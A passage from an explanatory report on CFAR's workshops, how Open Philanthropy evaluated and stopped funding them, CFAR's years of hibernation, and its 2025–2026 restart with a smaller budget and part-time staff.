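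CFAR also interviewed some of its most successful alumni and asked what they would be doing if they had never encountered it. This was a clever question, because people who want to be polite will say they would be doing well anyway, which gives CFAR less credit. CFAR profiled 22 people, after leaving out five whose paths it seemed not to have affected much. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. The workshops seem to have moved people further along a path more often than they started them on one. AIRCS may have been different because it invited newcomers, but CFAR did not report how many of AIRCS's 12 successes had been new to AI safety.

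None of these figures has a comparison group. A randomised trial of AIRCS would probably have been too small to help. If 5 per cent of participants went into safety research, compared with 2 per cent of similar people who didn't attend, a trial would need nearly 600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AIRCS had only about 250 places in two years. CFAR and MIRI could more easily have followed up people they accepted who couldn't attend. That comparison would also have been small, but it would have given some idea of how many went into AI safety without the workshop.

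### How much a MIRI hire was worth

Even a perfect count of additional researchers would not measure how much good they did. CFAR acknowledged that its impact had "disproportionately benefited MIRI's research programs", and advised readers who thought MIRI's work had little value to lower their estimate of CFAR. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had already lowered its own estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI. A funder with that view would value the six AIRCS graduates at MIRI much less than six at OpenAI or FHI.

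### Open Philanthropy's own survey

In 2018 Open Philanthropy made evidence of improved careers its main test for CFAR. Between September and November 2020 it gathered evidence itself by asking people who did or wanted to do longtermist work what had helped them. It invited 242 people, paid each respondent $200, and received 217 replies, an unusually high response for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Its staff and advisers chose people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about.

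Respondents rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped me a lot", and −1, −3 and −10 for the equivalent levels of hindrance. If someone chose two answers, such as "slightly hindered" and "helped", it averaged the points. It also calculated scores that weighted each person's answers by a confidential estimate of how much good their career would do.

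These impact points were one of four measures:

| Measure | What it counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | The four things that had most increased a person's positive impact, named without a list | Few people named any one organisation |
| Free-text mentions | Anything a person brought up in answer to the open questions | Small and large effects counted equally |
| Impact points | Ratings of the 34 listed influences | The list could prompt people to give credit |
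| Top influences | The three most helpful influences in the tables | Also prompted, and ignored moderate effects |

When people named AIRCS or MSFP as a top factor or top influence, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Salamon had recommended. An equal split is reasonable for a joint program, but it can't show whether the influence came from CFAR's classes or MIRI's researchers.

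CFAR was in the second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong, whose members came near the top on some measures and much lower on others. The first tier, which did well on all measures, included the careers charity 80,000 Hours, FHI, and local and university effective altruism groups. CFAR came fourth for unweighted top factors, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents had named it, so a few different answers could have changed its rank. Open Philanthropy did not adjust the tiers for size or cost, so they can't show whether a dollar spent on CFAR did more than a dollar spent on 80,000 Hours.

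Survey respondents were also more likely to dislike groups and writings linked to the rationalist community than other influences, and more likely to report that they had done harm. This community grew up around LessWrong and includes CFAR. Open Philanthropy put ten of the 34 influences in this category and noted that some rationalist organisations did very well, but it did not publish CFAR's own score. Harm made up less than a tenth of the points for all but a few influences. The true share could be larger, because people whom a workshop had driven away from the field were unlikely to be invited to take the survey. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose described the results as "primarily data about success stories".

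The survey result most relevant to the camps was that respondents preferred hearing about effective altruism at about 16, which Open Philanthropy later cited in its 2021 call for youth programs. Only five respondents wished they had heard about it later. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, recognised that committed people may misremember their younger selves, but Open Philanthropy still treated the answers as "a meaningful update" in favour of outreach in high schools. The answers somewhat support the idea behind SPARC and ESPR, but a book or a website could also have reached these people at 16. Neither camp appears in the two published tiers.

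Rose thought most of the effects the survey recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018, so the survey probably reflects the mainline workshops and the early years of MSFP better than it does AIRCS. Open Philanthropy made its exit grant to CFAR in February 2020, seven months before the survey began, so the results did not affect that decision.

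## Why did the funding end, and what happened to CFAR?

In December 2019 CFAR told its supporters that Open Philanthropy had decided to stop its general support "at this time" and was recommending a partial exit grant of $375,000 for 2020. Neither organisation explained the decision when it announced the grant. CFAR ran few workshops after early 2020. When it advertised new ones in 2025, it described the years between as a hibernation.

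### What the exit grant bought

Open Philanthropy recommended the $375,000 grant in February 2020, after an investigation by Claire Zabel. It expected the money to provide "approximately one year of operating support", but CFAR planned to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so the grant would pay for a little over three months of its whole operation. Open Philanthropy may have meant a year of its own share of the costs, though the grant was only three quarters of what it usually gave CFAR in a year.

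At the start of December, CFAR was counting on about $1.4 million: $650,000 in cash, $575,000 in grants it expected to receive, and the money MIRI owed it for AIRCS and MSFP. That was enough for 12 months, and CFAR generally aimed for 18. The expected grants probably included the exit grant, since CFAR already knew about it. If so, CFAR could have lasted about nine months without that grant.

CFAR was in no immediate danger of closing. It had spent about $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019, or $140,000 a month, and was already planning to cut that to about $115,000 a month. But a year at the lower rate would still cost $1.38 million, and Open Philanthropy's usual contribution would have covered more than a third of that. CFAR said it was looking for new donors to avoid "major cutbacks".

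CFAR's other funders could not easily fill the gap. Apart from helping to buy the house in Bodega Bay, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had given only about $300,000 in 2018. CFAR planned to apply for $225,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of work on humanity's long-term future, but this would only renew income it already had. Workshops brought in about $240,000, or 16 per cent of CFAR's income, in the first eleven months of 2019.

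The house added to CFAR's financial difficulties. In 2018 CFAR spent $2.6 million, about 40 per cent of it on buying and renovating the house, and it spent roughly $400,000 more than it received that year. A permanent venue made each workshop cheaper and quicker to organise, but CFAR needed to run plenty of workshops to benefit from the saving, and it had to pay the mortgage however few it ran. After 2020 it ran fewer programs there and had few outside bookings. CFAR later called the house "a significant net expense" in those years.

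### Possible reasons for the decision

The funding most likely ended because CFAR had not passed the test Open Philanthropy set in 2018, which was to provide adequate evidence that its workshops improved careers, though this is only an inference. CFAR still could not say with any confidence what the workshops had achieved. In its December 2019 progress report, it also admitted that it had been very bad at explaining its goals to funders, to effective altruists in general and even to its own staff. Its name led some people to think it wanted to make the whole population more rational, when it wanted to spread a particular set of reasoning habits among a particular group. For 2020, CFAR planned to hire someone to help collect data and to set up an outside board that would publish reviews of its progress, but Open Philanthropy had already made its decision.

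Open Philanthropy was still interested in recruiting people to work on AI risk. In November 2019 it increased its support for MIRI, which paid for part of AIRCS, and it repeated its usual hopes for CFAR's workshops when it described the exit grant. Since it could support the AI workshops through MIRI, it may have seen less reason to fund the rest of CFAR.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the same field with money from donors in effective altruism, made a different choice that year. In April it gave CFAR three times as much as it gave MIRI. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists a further $150,000 that it recommended for CFAR but that an anonymous donor paid instead. One of the fund's managers cautioned that this later recommendation was not a firm endorsement of CFAR's long-term plans, so the two funders may have disagreed less than their decisions suggest.

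The 2018 harassment allegations may also have counted against CFAR. It spent a long time investigating its own mistakes in the case, then changed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct. The timing fits, but Open Philanthropy did not mention the case when it described the exit grant.

### Burnout, the pandemic and a change of mind

CFAR had been losing staff before it lost Open Philanthropy's support. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by December 2019, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. A typical employee spent about a third of their working days on workshops, worked nearly all their waking hours during them, and had little time left to improve at their job. CFAR was considering splitting 2020 into three-month sprints, with a month after each for study, personal projects and rest. It still had enough people to run many workshops, but considerably fewer than in 2017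 and 2018.

Open Philanthropy meant its first general support grant to relieve some of this pressure by paying for administrative and operations staff. A former employee who commented on the progress report thought the problem had little to do with a shortage of operations staff. This person said they had taken over from a colleague who had burned out, and had left "fairly burnt" as well. That is one person's experience, but they worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, which covers most of the period in which CFAR was spending the first grant.

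Losing the grant added to the strain. In CFAR's fundraising appeal that winter, Timothy Telleen-Lawton wrote that uncertain funding was making long-term plans and promises difficult. Staff also had to spend more time raising money, which left less time for the workshops.

Open Philanthropy recommended the exit grant a month before the authorities around San Francisco ordered residents to stay at home in March 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain the decision. A CFAR workshop brought a few dozen people together in one house, most of them in shared bedrooms, which made it especially risky to run that year. CFAR lost its workshop fees and its work on AIRCS. As of 2023, MIRI still had no new AIRCS workshops planned.

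By 2022 CFAR was able to run workshops again. That autumn it held four in the Czech Republic, all free to participants, at a time when funding for such projects was easier to find. Nearly a quarter of its workshop days in 2018 and 2019 had been in Europe, mostly in the Czech Republic, where a local effective altruism association helped with logistics. After those four workshops in 2022, CFAR did not hold another mainline workshop for three years.

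Anna Salamon's later account offers a reason for the long gap. In CFAR's fundraising post at the end of 2025, she wrote that during the old workshops she was "scared about AI risk, all the time". She had judged participants mostly by whether they might do good work on AI safety or, failing that, donate, help organise the alumni or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to take much notice of people with unfamiliar practical skills or ways of doing research, who might have had a lot to teach the staff. She thought that she and other leaders had passed these narrow standards on to the alumni, and that staff had too often tried to do something "to" participants, many of whom had come expecting it.

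Salamon wrote that she hesitated to run workshops again mainly because she did not know whether CFAR could change this. In CFAR's announcement of the restart, she described "something of an existential crisis in 2020". She had come to believe that some common strategies for getting large numbers of people to think alike were useless, and that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had relied on them too much.

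Salamon was looking back after five years and asking for donations to a changed organisation, so she may have given her own change of mind too much weight. But CFAR had run workshops in 2022 and kept its house throughout, and in 2025 it estimated that selling the house would pay for a few years at its much reduced budget. Lack of money limited what CFAR could do, but Salamon's doubts seem to explain the years after 2022 better.

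Her criticism also applies to what Open Philanthropy wanted. Because Open Philanthropy judged CFAR mainly on improved careers, CFAR had good reason to pay most attention to the participants most likely to change careers.

### SPARC's different course

Open Philanthropy supported SPARC for longer than it supported CFAR. Its 2022 grant for the camp went through CFAR two and a half years after CFAR's own exit grant, when CFAR was running very little itself. Open Philanthropy was evidently still willing to send money through CFAR for a camp that others managed.

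Other funders also admired the camps. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in 2019 that he considered SPARC and ESPR among the most cost-effective ways of getting "excellent people" interested in work on the long-term future. He said this in passing, while recommending a grant to a young man who had helped at both camps, and gave no figures to support it.

SPARC's own exit grant, in 2024, would cover between one and two summers at the organisers' current cost estimate. The camp has continued after the money ran out, but it is now a few days shorter, and its organisers sought extra donations for 2026 through Manifund, a fundraising site. A summer camp can be shortened when money is scarce, but CFAR had year-round staff and a mortgage to pay.

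### The restart

CFAR held a mainline workshop in California in November 2025, its first since 2022. CFAR said it "went quite well". About two thirds of the material came from the old curriculum. The newer classes covered subjects such as pride in craftsmanship and where people find the energy for difficult work. CFAR also began calling itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid suggesting it was the only one, and asked others to do the same. Several readers objected that the phrase was awkward, and CFAR soon made the request optional.

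The larger change was in CFAR's purpose. Salamon wrote that it was no longer trying to recruit people for AI safety or to persuade anyone to support better AI policy. Between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of its donations had come from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Many participants from effective altruism had also found the workshop fee easier to accept because they thought attending would make them more effective. Salamon said she did not know whether the new approach could support itself, and that if it failed she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

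The restarted CFAR is also much smaller, by its own figures. The table's monthly spending for 2025 is the money available divided by the number of months CFAR expected it to last.

| | December 2019 | End of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Money available or expected | about $1.4 million | about $129,000 |
| Time it would last | 12 months | 4 months |
| Monthly spending | $115,000 | about $32,000 |
| Instructors | mostly full-time | all part-time |
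| Workshop fee | $3,900 | $2,000–$5,000, depending on income |

The move to part-time instructors was partly a response to the burnout. Salamon recalled that many people at the old CFAR had worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compared the effect to life in a travelling band. She also wanted staff to have other sources of income and meaning, so that they could consider closing CFAR without fearing what it would do to their own lives. Paying people for a few hours a week is cheaper, too.

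Even so, the workshops were losing money. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026. It budgeted another $72,000 for administration and $25,000 for developing classes. The house would cost about $285,000, most of which CFAR hoped to recover by renting it to other groups. According to CFAR, SFF had given it $150,000 in 2025 and a private donor another $166,000. CFAR asked the public for $125,000, or $200,000 if possible.

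Some people who knew the old CFAR thought it should stay closed. When CFAR announced its restart, Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote its handbook, replied that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He wrote that certain staff had at times put their own aims, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests, although he thought this had not been a problem for more than 95 per cent of participants. He felt unable to give details. Salamon rejected the charge, saying that she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told people when she had an interest in recruiting them for AI safety.

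Another commenter, who had worked on AIRCS, recognised a milder version of the problem. Staff there might spend days in deep personal conversation with a participant and then decide quite quickly, in a meeting, that the person was not good enough for MIRI. Arthur Milchior had found this situation very uncomfortable as a candidate. The commenter thought the staff had handled it well overall and knew of nobody they had exploited or treated badly. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without details from Sabien.

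The workshops also carried a medical risk. Salamon knew of two participants, out of about 1,800, who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or soon after a workshop. She noted that meditation retreats and other intensive courses can also trigger such episodes in people prone to them. CFAR now advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

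CFAR held its second pilot workshop in Texas in January 2026 but fell short of its fundraising goal. The next workshop it announced was for 30 September, in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had hoped to run about four workshops in 2026 but seems to have scheduled only two, probably in part because of the fundraising shortfall. On 3 December two of its staff, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026), invited applications in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* for another Bay Area workshop from 23 to 27 March 2027. They likened it to "other workshops we've been running recently", which suggests, but does not confirm, that the September workshop went ahead.
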